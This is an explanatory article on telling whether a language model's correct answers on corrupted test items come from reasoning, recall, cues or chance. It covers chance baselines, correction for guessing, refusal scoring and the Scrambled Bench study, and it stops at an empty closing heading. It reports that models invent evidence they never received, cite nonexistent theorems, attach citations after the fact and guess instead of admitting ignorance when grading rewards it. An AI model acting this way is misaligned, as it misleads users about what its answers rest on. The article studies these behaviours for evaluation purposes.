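# How to tell whether a model's correct answers on corrupted inputs come from reasoning, chance or hallucination

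## What a correct answer on a corrupted input can mean

Researchers usually test an AI language model on questions with known answers and report its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. A corrupted input is a test item they have damaged on purpose, for example by scrambling the letters of a passage, cutting a problem off halfway, deleting the question, or withholding or replacing an image. Comparing accuracy on damaged and undamaged items helps show what a score measures, because a model that needs the passage should do badly without it.

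Models often do better than that. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave leading models questions with retrieved documents. When the documents lacked enough information to answer, the models were still right 35–62% of the time. Those correct answers could come from anything between lucky guesses and sound inference, and accuracy alone can't show which.

### One test item in six versions

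In an invented reading-comprehension item, the question is when a ferry was due to leave, and the options are six, seven, nine and eleven. Getting the right answer, seven, requires subtraction. Nine is the only clock time in the passage, and it is included as an option to catch readers who simply copy it.

| Version | What the model receives | Can a reader still work out "seven"? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The ferry left the pier at nine, two hours late because of fog. | Yes |
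| Letters scrambled | Teh reyfr tfle hte eipr ta ienn, wto uorhs aelt ebsucea fo gof. | Yes, after unscrambling |
| Letters replaced at random | Qmu zvkda orwj xbi gecn ul htsp, kyo wadrm fqix vnolzub je ctg. | No |
| Cut short | The ferry left the pier at nine | No, the delay is missing |
| Question removed | The intact passage and the four options | No, though the passage narrows the choice |
| Passage swapped | The ferry left the pier at eleven, two hours late because of ice. | No, the answer is now nine |

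Scrambling leaves every letter in its word, so a reader can usually recover the original. The letters of "ferry" can be arranged in 60 distinct ways, but only a few, such as "ferry" and "fryer", spell English words. Some scrambled words are ambiguous on their own ("aelt" could be "late", "tale" or "teal"), but the rest of the sentence shows which one is meant. Random replacement preserves only the word's length, because every five-letter string is equally likely to replace "ferry" or any other five-letter word.

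Cutting a passage short may or may not remove information needed to answer the question. The cut after "nine" removes the delay, which is needed, but a cut after "late" would have removed only the fog, which is not. Visible damage is a poor guide to whether the needed information survives here, because the scrambled passage looks far worse than the shortened one.

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) compared scrambling with replacement by measuring accuracy on the original passage, on one with scrambled letters and on one with random letters. The original gave the upper reference (the intact condition) and the random letters gave the lower one (the floor condition). They removed 73 of 419 questions by hand because even the undamaged evidence did not settle the answer, so a correct answer would have shown little about reading. Their scrambling left Arabic numerals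 unchanged. That would give away much of the ferry item, so its numbers are written as words.

### Six explanations of the answer "seven"

A model that answers "seven" on a damaged version may have guessed correctly. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, which is the chance baseline for this item.

The model may also have used a *cue*, a feature of the remaining input that predicts the answer without the skill the item tests. Suppose test writers seldom make the smallest or largest number correct. A model that has learned this pattern from other tests will choose between the two middle options, seven and nine, and will be right about half the time with or without the passage.

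*Recall* means producing the answer because the item was in the training data. The presence of test items or their answers in that data is called contamination. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), all nine models could complete a well-known riddle ("I speak without a mouth and hear without ears") almost word for word from its first 40%. To recall an answer, a model needs only enough of the item to identify it. If an item concerns real people or places, a model can also answer from memory of the facts, even if the item itself was never in the data.

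A model may also produce *invented evidence*, describing content it never received as if it were in the input. For example, a model given random letters may write that the passage mentions a seven o'clock timetable, and choose seven. Models also describe images that nobody attached. The invention doesn't explain why the answer is right. It may match the correct answer by luck, or a cue or a memory may have steered it, so this explanation often needs to be combined with one of the others.

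*Reconstruction* means working out the original content from the damaged input, as a reader does in getting from "ienn" to "nine". *Inference from what remains* means working out the answer without recovering the original. In the cut passage, the ferry leaves at nine. People seldom ask when a ferry was due unless it left at a different time, and ferries run late more often than early. That leaves six and seven, and a random guess between them is right half the time. Narrowing the answers this way counts as using a cue if the item is meant to test subtraction, but as inference if it is meant to test practical judgement, since that is the skill being used.

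Joren and colleagues give a less artificial example of inference, a question that depended on which series the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to. The documents described it as a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer the connection between the game and the character.

### What counts as reasoning

The field has no settled definition of reasoning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) cites a survey that defines it as thinking logically and systematically, but that also includes an informal kind that relies on intuition and experience. This definition is so broad that almost any correct answer would satisfy it.

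An operational definition is more useful for tests. Reasoning means using the available information in a way that would give a different answer if that information were different. A model that reasons about the ferry answers seven when the passage has "nine", and nine when the passage has "eleven". Changing fog to ice should make no difference. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics problems, where edits that alter the meaning should change a reasoning model's answer and paraphrases should not. A model that works from memory may keep its answer when the meaning changes and give a different one when only the wording changes.

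An answer that changes when the passage changes is not enough to show reasoning. A model that copies the clock time answers nine for the original passage and eleven after the swap, so its answer follows the text but is wrong both times.

A long written derivation also doesn't prove that a correct answer came from reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini-2.5-Flash simple factual questions and replaced its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the answer, with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still higher than when the model answered directly, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Part of the benefit of a trace therefore doesn't depend on its content.

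Højer holds that measurements of this kind show only how stable a model's statistical mapping from text to text is, and that logical thinking would require more. That may be right, but the operational definition does not settle the question, because someone relying on the answer mainly needs to know whether it depended on the information.

### How a hallucination and a correct answer occur together

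"Hallucination" has several meanings as well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible but incorrect statements that come from guessing under uncertainty, so a correct answer can never be a hallucination in that sense. Research on summarisation has used it for anything a reader cannot infer from the source text, true or false. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much of this content was true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a completion date for the manuscript that the source does not contain.

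*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) combines these usages by requiring evaluators to first name a reference, such as a document, a database or the world. A model hallucinates when at least one claim in its output is false according to that reference. This is the most practical definition for corrupted inputs because it lets evaluators judge an answer separately from the model's claim about where it came from. Suppose a model receives random letters and replies that, according to the passage, the ferry was due at seven. "Seven" is correct according to the answer key, but the reply is false according to the input, because the passage doesn't mention a ferry or a time.

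It is not rare for a correct answer to come with false statements in the reasoning. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly computes the side of a right triangle but cites a nonexistent "Cosine Square Theorem". In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) examined the reasoning traces of six open models on knowledge questions and found that roughly 25–55% of the sentences contained a false statement. In their illustrative example, a trace places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts this, and still ends with the correct answer. They attribute part of the problem to training that rewards only the final answer, because it also reinforces the false statements that come before a correct one.

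Traces that contain false statements are less likely to lead to correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked the individual facts in traces on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Traces with at least one false fact led to a correct answer 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% for traces with none. On a second set, EntityQuestions, the figures were 32.2% and 71.1%. Some of the gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. The questions in both sets were uncorrupted and answered from memory. More than a quarter of the traces with a false fact still led to a correct answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the trace before it is true.

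### Supported answers and grounded answers

An answer is *supported* if the information available to the model is enough to justify it. It is *grounded* if it depends on the relevant evidence and would change if that evidence changed. Readers can judge support by reading the input and the answer, but testing groundedness normally takes an experiment because it concerns how the model arrived at the answer.

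An answer can be supported by a passage without being grounded in it. For example, a model given the intact ferry passage might answer "seven" because the item was in its training data. The passage justifies the answer, but the model would have answered "seven" after the swap too. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) describes the same situation with citations, where a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is accurate, but the document did not influence the answer. In the paper's experiment, the model added up to 57% of citations after the fact in this way.

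An answer can also be grounded in the passage without being supported by it. Suppose a model receives only "The ferry left the pier at nine" and tends to subtract two hours from any departure time in a question about delays. It gives the correct answer, "seven", but would answer "nine" if the passage had "eleven" instead. The answer depends on the passage, but nothing in the cut passage justifies subtracting two hours.

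Philosophers similarly distinguish having good reasons for a belief from believing it for those reasons (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes one account, close to the test for a grounded answer, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason.

AI researchers use "grounded" in different ways, which makes results easy to misread. *GRACE* (2026) labels a question "grounded" if a reader can derive its answer from the passage alone, which is support in the sense above. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) studies models that diagnose faults in databases, and counts a correct diagnosis as grounded if the model inspected at least half of the accepted evidence. On average across seven models, 18% of correct diagnoses did not meet this threshold. Kwok and colleagues note that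 inspecting evidence does not establish causal dependence on it, since a model can open the right file and still guess.

An answer can match real-world facts without being supported by the input. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave models short texts about ordinary people who shared a celebrity's name and asked for the person's occupation, age and country as stated or implied in the text. When the text was silent, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for made-up names. Across all such unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so a check against facts about the celebrity would have passed nearly all of them.

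### What each explanation predicts

The table below gives the accuracy to expect on the ferry item if each explanation alone applies. Answers are scored against the original key, "seven", even after the swap, when a careful reader would answer "nine". The rows for chance, cues and recall each describe a model that uses only that method, whatever the input. The other rows describe a model that reads legible passages correctly. When something is damaged or missing, it can use only the resource named in the row, and it guesses if that doesn't settle the answer. For example, when the question is missing, a model using inference can narrow the options to seven and nine, the two times the passage can yield, and then guesses between them.

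High accuracy on scrambled letters can come from either recall or reconstruction, and the random-letter version distinguishes them. A model can score 50% on the cut passage by using a cue or by inferring from the remaining text, but only the cue still gives 50% on random letters. Chance and invented evidence give the same accuracy on random letters, so a tester has to read what the model wrote to tell them apart.

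Real models mix these routes, and swap results need particular care. A model answering purely from memory would give the old answer, but models tend to follow the passage they are given. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), when three small models answered after reading a misleading passage, they repeated its planted answer 59.6% of the time and gave the correct one from memory only 4.3% of the time. Wang and Song's three models never chose the remembered label when the text contradicted it, although one of them drew on memory when the text didn't provide the answer. In *MemoReason* (2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues replaced the real names and numbers in passages with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7 points, yet the models rarely gave the remembered answer. A model can therefore follow a swapped passage and still rely on memory when the passage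 is missing, so a tester needs to try both versions.

| Source of the correct answers | Intact | Letters scrambled | Letters random | Cut after "nine" | No question | Passage swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cue in the options | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recall of the item | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
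| Invented evidence that happens to fit | near 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | near 0% |
| Reconstruction | near 100% | near 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% | near 0% |
| Inference from what remains | near 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | near 0% |

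## Chance baselines and the scoring of guesses

A blind guess on the four-option ferry item is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer on random letters is weak evidence that the model did anything but guess. Over a few hundred items the luck averages out, and a tester can compare a model's accuracy with the accuracy expected from guessing. The tester first has to work out that expected accuracy for the test in question and decide how to handle models that refuse to guess.

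### Chance and majority baselines

Blind guessing on items with k options is right 1/k of the time on average. If the number of options varies, the chance baseline is the average of 1/k over the items. Suppose a test has 100 items with four options and 100 with eight. A guesser can expect 25 + 12.5 = 37.5 correct answers out of 200, or 18.75%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, six, gives 16.7%, which is too low.

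Reducing the number of options can make a model look better than it is. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) gave models 26 versions of each five-option medical exam question. Some versions reordered the options, some replaced a wrong option with "none of the above", and some cut the list to two or three. BioMistral, a small medical model, was right on 38% of the original questions but on 58% of all the versions. Much of that gain comes from the shorter lists, which raise the chance baseline from 20% to about 33%. On the versions that kept five options, its accuracy was 43%.

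The majority baseline is the accuracy of always choosing the answer position that is most often correct. If A is correct on 70 of 200 items, a model that always answers A scores 35% without reading anything. Shuffling the options brings this baseline close to chance. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models understand films, games and other arts, shuffles its options. On 1,407 questions with five or more options, no position was correct more than 18.2% of the time. Yet 28 models chose option A 30.9% of the time, although it was correct on only 15.9% of the questions.

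If an option has the same wording in every question, a model can also beat chance by always choosing it, if it is correct too often. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, adds the option "No other option is correct" to its questions. It makes this the right answer on exactly 1/k of them, where k is the number of options, so that a model that always chose it would score no better than chance.

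### Correcting accuracy for guessing

Chance-adjusted accuracy estimates how many of the answers a model knew. It assumes that the model either knows an answer, and is then always right, or guesses blindly among all k options. If the model knows a share s of the items, its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k

Solving for s gives the chance-adjusted accuracy:

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

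A model that gets 64 of 200 four-option items right has an accuracy of 32%. Its score adjusted for chance is (0.32 − 0.25)/0.75, or 9.3%. That would mean it knew about 19 answers, guessed the other 181 and got about 45 of those right.

Some exams do the same thing by deducting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so 64 right and 136 wrong earn 64 − 45.3 = 18.7 points out of 200, which is again 9.3%. The two methods always agree, because accuracy − (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1) simplifies to the formula above. A blind guesser gets three answers wrong for every one right, on average, and so scores zero on average. Raman and colleagues score their models this way and call the result "normalized accuracy".

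If every item has the same number of options and every model answers every item, the correction can't change the models' ranking. It matters more when the number of options varies, and then it works best when applied to each item separately, as Fan and colleagues do. On the mixed test above, a model that knows all the four-option answers and guesses the rest gets 56% right, while one that knows all the eight-option answers and guesses the rest gets 62.5%. Both know half the answers, and correcting each item separately gives both 50%. Correcting their overall accuracy with the average baseline gives 46% and 54%.

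### Where the correction fails

Models can often rule out some options without being able to identify the answer. A model that rules out six and eleven on the ferry item, and then guesses between the other two options, is right half the time. If it does the same on every item, it scores about 50%, which the formula corrects to a third. That wrongly implies that the model could answer one item in three, when it could only narrow down the options on each.

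Some wrong options are also more attractive than others. A model that copies the clock time from the intact ferry passage always answers nine, so on items built this way its accuracy is 0% and its adjusted score is −33%. A score below zero can therefore come from a model that uses the passage but chooses the wrong option designed to attract it, rather than from one that guesses without any information.

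Position bias can raise or lower the score. In *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, Radha and Goktas (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 198 difficult science questions. The model was right 42.9% of the time when the correct answer was always in position A and 23.5% when it was always in position D. After adjustment for guessing, these scores become 24% and −2%, so the model seems able to answer either about a quarter of the questions or none, depending on the position of the correct answer.

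### Whether the score could still be luck

An adjusted score above zero may still be luck. If a model guesses blindly on n items with k options each, the number it gets right follows a binomial distribution with mean n/k and standard deviation √(n × 1/k × (1 − 1/k)). For 200 four-option items, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.1. A score of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above that mean, and a blind guesser would do at least that well about 1.6% of the time.

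This calculation holds only if the tester ran one test. Researchers often try several prompts and report the best one. If a blind guesser takes the test with 20 independent prompt variants, the chance that at least one scores at least 64 is 1 − 0.984^20, or a little over a quarter. The best of the 20 will typically score 61 or 62, which would look like a real effect if reported alone. To keep the risk of a lucky result below 5%, a tester should require 61 correct answers from a single prompt but 69 from the best of 20. A simpler solution is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its accuracy on another.

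The same problem arises when researchers try many models or kinds of damage and report whichever result stands out. A model tends to repeat some of its answers when the prompt for the same items is varied, so the results are seldom fully independent. That makes a lucky best score less likely than the calculation suggests, but it also means that several good scores may come from the same lucky guesses.

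The binomial test also assumes that a model without information has a 1/k chance of answering each item correctly. Shuffling each item's options independently ensures this even for a model that always answers A, but not for one that uses cues in the wording of the options, because the cues move with the options. A score well above chance rules out blind guessing, though the model may still have used a cue or recalled the item.

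### What repeated trials rule out

Asking the same question many times is a more direct way to expose random guessing. Cavalin and colleagues calculate that ten independent guesses at a five-option question will include at least six correct answers 0.6% of the time, and that all ten will be correct about once in ten million attempts. On their 1,273-question medical test, a blind guesser would get at least six of ten right on about eight questions, and would almost certainly not get all ten right on any question.

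Independence is again a doubtful assumption, because a model set to give its most probable answer will usually repeat itself when it receives an identical prompt. If it gave an arbitrary but fixed answer to each question, about a fifth of those answers would be correct, and it would get ten out of ten on roughly 255 of the 1,273 questions by chance alone.

Varying the options between trials removes some of these stable biases. When Cavalin and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model got every version right, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% to 73%. MedLlama3, a smaller medical model, fell from 74% to 18%. Its original score was far too high for blind guessing, so most of the drop must come from something else, such as sensitivity to the order of the options or to which wrong options were included.

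Cavalin and colleagues treat full consistency as a sign of real knowledge. That standard is too strict in one way, since a model with an independent 98% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 26 right only 59% of the time. It is also too lenient, because shuffling the options detects a bias towards position A but not towards an option's content. A model biased towards "seven" for no good reason will choose it wherever it appears, and so will get every version of the ferry item right.

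A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something and then to judge or use it. In one test, a model rewrote a question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to answer the new question. Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the agreement rates for chance with the same formula as above, and some of the corrected rates were negative. In a set of clinical cases, the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores. This is only a correlation, but it is a good reason not to treat consistency as a measure of correctness.

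### Refusals and invalid answers

A model can score below chance just because it doesn't answer in the required form, not because it is worse than a guesser. *MUSEBENCH* also has questions with two to four correct options, which count as right only if the model picks exactly the correct set. Random answers were right 6.04% of the time, but Video-XL-2 was right only 0.11% of the time, even though its adjusted score on single-answer questions was 29.9%. A model that always picks only one option would produce this pattern, because one option is never the complete answer to these questions.

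Refusals have a similar effect. The table shows three imaginary models on 200 four-option items, with three ways of scoring the refusals.

| Model | Correct | Refusals count as 0 | Refusals count as 1/k | Refusals reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on 120 items, refuses 80 | 30 | 15% | 25% | 25% of answers correct, 40% refused |
| Knows 60, guesses on 60, refuses 80 | 75 | 37.5% | 47.5% | 62.5% of answers correct, 40% refused |
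| Knows 60, guesses on 140 | 95 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% of answers correct, none refused |

Counting refusals as 0 puts the model in the top row ten points below chance. It also puts the middle model ten points behind the bottom one, although both know 60 answers. Counting each refusal as 1/k of a correct answer removes both differences. This is the same as the exam rule with blanks scored as 0. But the score then doesn't distinguish refusing from guessing, and a user might much prefer a refusal. Reporting refusals separately keeps that information, but a model can raise its accuracy by answering only the easy items, so accuracy and the refusal rate have to appear together.

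How refusals are scored matters for corrupted inputs because models are likely to refuse more often when the text is unreadable. If a model refuses most of the random-letter items and each refusal counts as 0, its accuracy on those items falls well below the 25% chance level. This widens the gap between intact and random text, so a tester may overestimate how much the model gained from reading. Scoring each refusal as 1/k, where k is the number of answer options, keeps accuracy on random text near chance. This is better for comparing conditions, as long as the tester also reports the refusal rate.

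Invalid outputs need separate treatment because they may hide an answer that the model would have given in another format. Raman and colleagues took the probabilities that models assign to each possible next piece of text and kept only those for valid option letters. If a model gives B 9% and the other three letters 1% between them, rescaling these to total 100% makes the model look 90% confident in B. An alternative that Raman and colleagues propose mixes in an even spread over the options, weighted by how much probability went to other text, which leaves B only slightly above 25%. B is the top choice under both methods, so only the apparent confidence changes, not the accuracy. They also report how often a model's preferred output was not a valid option.

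### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading encourages models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its guidelines such a reply can still score lower than one with factual errors.

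"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). A model with probability p of being right then averages p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points if it answers. It should answer at 90% confidence, where the average is 0.6 points, but at 50% the average is −1, so "I don't know", which scores 0, is better. On the random-letter ferry item, a blind guess averages 0.25 points under right-or-wrong grading and −2 points with this penalty.

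The old exam deduction is a special case of this rule, with t set to 1/k and a penalty of 1/(k − 1). On four-option items, answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 25% confident. This removes the expected gain from blind guessing but still rewards a guess between two remaining options. A tester who wants correct answers to reflect knowledge needs a higher threshold and has to tell the model about it beforehand, because a penalty applied afterwards can't influence whether it answers.

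Kalai and colleagues prove which answer earns the most points. They leave open how much of the guessing by current models comes from such incentives, and whether existing models would adjust their answers to a stated threshold. A tester can check the second question by comparing refusals and errors at several thresholds.

### Splitting accuracy into guessing, memorization and reasoning

Radha and Goktas try to calculate how much of a model's accuracy comes from reasoning, memorization and guessing. They assume that the model uses one of the three on each question, with probabilities that add up to 1. They also assume that reasoning is always right and guessing is right a quarter of the time. They use "memorization" to mean preferring one answer position. It is always right when the correct answer is in that position and right a quarter of the time when it is elsewhere.

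Call the accuracy F when the correct answer is in the favoured position and O when it is in another. With M, R and G for the shares of memorization, reasoning and guessing, the equations are:

F = M + R + G/4

O = M/4 + R + G/4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M = (F − O)/0.75. Because the shares add up to 1, the second equation also gives R = (O − 0.25)/0.75. The "reasoning" share is therefore the chance-adjusted accuracy at the other positions, and it has all the problems of that measure. In the paper's worked example, F is 80% and O is 45%, so memorization is about 47% and the other two shares are about 27% each.

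These shares depend heavily on the assumed success rates. For instance, a model that always picks A is always wrong when the answer is C, so it is odd to assume that a model relying on a preference for A is right a quarter of the time in that case. The table shows the shares implied by the same two accuracies if this rate is zero, and if reasoning is right only 80% of the time.

| Assumption | Position preference | Reasoning | Guessing |
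|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| Position preference is always wrong elsewhere | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| Reasoning is right 80% of the time | 47% | 36% | 17% |

All three rows reproduce the observed accuracies exactly, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Yet the largest share changes from position preference to reasoning across the rows. Radha and Goktas report that their model's predictions closely match the observed accuracy on questions where it is above 40%. This is weak support because they calculate the shares from the same accuracies they then predict. The match has to be exact unless the equations give an impossible value, such as a negative share of reasoning, which happens when O is below 25%.

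They also found that the reasoning share rose as they shuffled the answers on more of the questions, and they interpret this as a change of strategy. But if each question is a separate prompt, the model has no information about whether the others were shuffled. Shuffling narrows the gap between the two accuracies, and the equations give a lower estimate of memorization when the gap is narrower, regardless of the model's strategy.

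The names of the shares are also misleading. A model that remembers the text of the correct answer will find it in any position, so the method counts recall as reasoning, along with the use of cues in the wording of the options. The method can measure only how far accuracy depends on the position of the answer. To identify a share of reasoning, a tester would need to know how often each strategy succeeds and to add conditions in which recall, cues and reasoning lead to different answers.

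## Scrambled text and the recovery of its meaning

Scrambling the letters of a passage helps separate these strategies, but high accuracy on scrambled text is evidence of reconstruction only if the model would have done worse without the passage.

### Why scrambled letters are hard for a language model

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The model receives a code number for each token and can't read the token's letters directly from that code. A familiar word like "apple" may be a single token, while the scrambled "apepl" may become "ap", "e" and "pl", an example from *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025). In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025), the small model Gemma2-9B spelled 97.4%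 of 814 single-token words correctly, yet it often reported letters that a word didn't have.

Scrambled letter order is a bigger obstacle than unusual tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its performance across 20 benchmarks when it received correctly spelled text one character at a time. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B solved 93.6% of the original problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 88.3% when it received them one character at a time. It solved only 35.8% when they shuffled the letters of every word of three or more letters.

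Models' internal states also provide evidence of reconstruction. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models correctly ordered text split into single characters. The models' internal states allowed the researchers to identify 51–97% of the tokens that the tokenizer would normally have produced. Removing the traces of these tokens from the early layers lowered accuracy substantially, so the models were using the words they had rebuilt.

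Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis with scrambled words in *Word Form Matters*. They measured how closely a Llama model's representation of a scrambled word matched that of the original, with 1 being a perfect match. The score was close to 1 when they scrambled a quarter of the inner letters, but only about 0.5 when they scrambled all of them. Hiding the rest of the sentence made little difference. But they used only words of at least ten letters, which seldom have anagrams. Context matters more for short words like "aelt" in the ferry passage. According to *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025), context is usually enough to identify the word, because words that are easy to confuse when scrambled, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in very different contexts.

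### The Scrambled Bench study

Cao and colleagues made the first systematic test of heavily scrambled text, which they named Scrambled Bench. To avoid passages that the models had memorised, they took questions from RealtimeQA, a weekly news quiz, dated between 17 March and 4 August 2023. The version of GPT-4 they tested was from 14 March. They scrambled words in three ways:

| Scrambling | Letters that stay in place | "ferry" might become |
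|---|---|---|
| Random | None | reyfr |
| Keep first | The first | fyrre |
| Keep first and last | The first and last | frery |

The models had two tasks, restoring the original sentence and answering a multiple-choice question about it. One question asked who won the 2023 Masters golf tournament, and the winner, Jon Rahm, appeared in the scrambled report as "oJn amRh". Restoring text is an unusual instruction, and a model might fail at it for that reason alone, so the researchers also included question answering, which is routine.

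### Measuring how much of the text a model restores

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The recovery rate is the share of this distance that the model removes:

recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) / distance before

"Before" is the distance from the scrambled sentence to the original, and "after" is the distance from the model's version to the original. The paper prints the numerator as "after" minus "before", which would give a perfect restoration a rate of −100%. This must be a misprint, because the paper's tables show positive rates for successful restoration.

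When every word was randomly scrambled, the sentences were on average about 135 edits away from the originals. GPT-4 reduced this distance to 5.5 edits, a recovery rate of 95.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced it to 29.8, a rate of 77.9%. Llama-2-70B increased the distance to 181, so its recovery rate was negative. Its rate was 71.3% when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place.

The recovery rate weights every character equally, although some matter much more than others. If a model restored the ferry passage except for writing "ten" instead of "two", only two edits would remain, but a reader could no longer work out when the ferry was due.

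### Measuring how much the passage helps

For the question-answering task, Cao and colleagues define the relative performance gain:

relative gain = (scrambled − floor) / (intact − floor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the floor is the accuracy on random letters. The denominator is the gain in accuracy from a readable passage, and the numerator is the part of that gain that remains after scrambling.

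Suppose a model scores 90% on intact passages, 80% on scrambled ones and 40% on random letters. A readable passage adds 50 points and a scrambled one adds 40, so the relative gain is 40/50 = 80%. Measuring from the 25% chance baseline instead would give 55/65, or about 85%. This figure is higher because it includes the 15 points that the model gains over guessing by using cues or general knowledge, without a readable passage. If the model also scored 40% on scrambled text, the scrambled passage would have added nothing and the relative gain would be zero, but the chance baseline would still give 15/65, or 23%.

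These are the results on the news questions with every word randomly scrambled:

| Model | Intact | Scrambled | Random letters | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.7% | 93.4% | 62.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.1% | 81.8% | 52.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 88.4% | 67.9% | 57.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 38.7% | 39.3% | −7% |

With the text scrambled, GPT-4 kept 96% of its original accuracy and 87.8% of the improvement that came from the passage. The paper describes the 87.8% as the share of original performance that GPT-4 kept. The two figures differ because GPT-4 got 62.1% right when the passage was random letters, even though the news was too recent for it to have memorised. A tester who ignored this baseline would credit reconstruction for many answers that GPT-4 could have given without the passage.

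### Choosing the floor

Replacing letters at random keeps the prompt's punctuation and layout. In Scrambled Bench, both random replacement and scrambling also keep the numerals, so subtracting the floor (accuracy on the random-letter text) removes any accuracy a model can get from the numerals alone. Deleting the passage would also delete the numerals, so the difference in accuracy would no longer come only from the letters. Substituting an unrelated passage could push accuracy below chance by pointing to a wrong option.

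The floor can also fall below chance, for instance if the model refuses to answer. On DREAM, a set of three-option questions about dialogues, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.1% with random letters. Random guessing would average 33.3%, and with about a thousand questions the shortfall is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 92.5% on intact dialogues and 45.6% on scrambled ones, so its relative gain was 29.4%. With a floor of 33.3%, the gain would have been 20.8%. Refusals may have lowered the scrambled score too, so neither figure is certain.

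### When the relative gain is misleading

Relative gain becomes unstable when the gap between intact and floor accuracy is small. On the 346 news questions, Llama-2-7B got 164 right with intact passages and 136 with random letters. Because the gap is 28 questions, one more correct answer on scrambled text raises the relative gain by 3.6 percentage points. For GPT-4, the gap is 123 questions, and one answer changes the relative gain by 0.8 points. Small fluctuations can also push it above 100%. With a fifth of the words scrambled, Falcon-40B got 205 questions right, one more than with intact passages, for a relative gain of 101.5%. A tester should therefore report the intact, scrambled and floor accuracies along with the relative gain, and omit the relative gain if the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

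Recall can affect the result in two ways. If a model can recall the answer from the question alone, its floor accuracy rises and the gap shrinks. Recall is harder to detect when it comes from the scrambled passage, where a few legible words may lead the model to answer from a news story in its training data. Random letters provide no such cue, so the measure counts this recall as reading. The 2023 questions avoided these problems for GPT-4, but a newer model's training data may well include reports of Rahm's win. Testers need new questions for each generation of models, or they can change a fact in the passage before scrambling it and check whether the answer changes too.

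A model can also find the answer by matching letters, without restoring the sentence. The other options in the golf question were Phil Mickelson, Tiger Woods and Scottie Scheffler, and only "Rahm" has the same letters as "amRh". The random-letter floor removes this clue, so the relative gain includes any benefit from it. The ferry item avoids the problem because "seven" doesn't appear in the passage. Scrambling the words in the options too wouldn't help, since they would still share their letters with the passage.

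### Restoring text and reasoning about it

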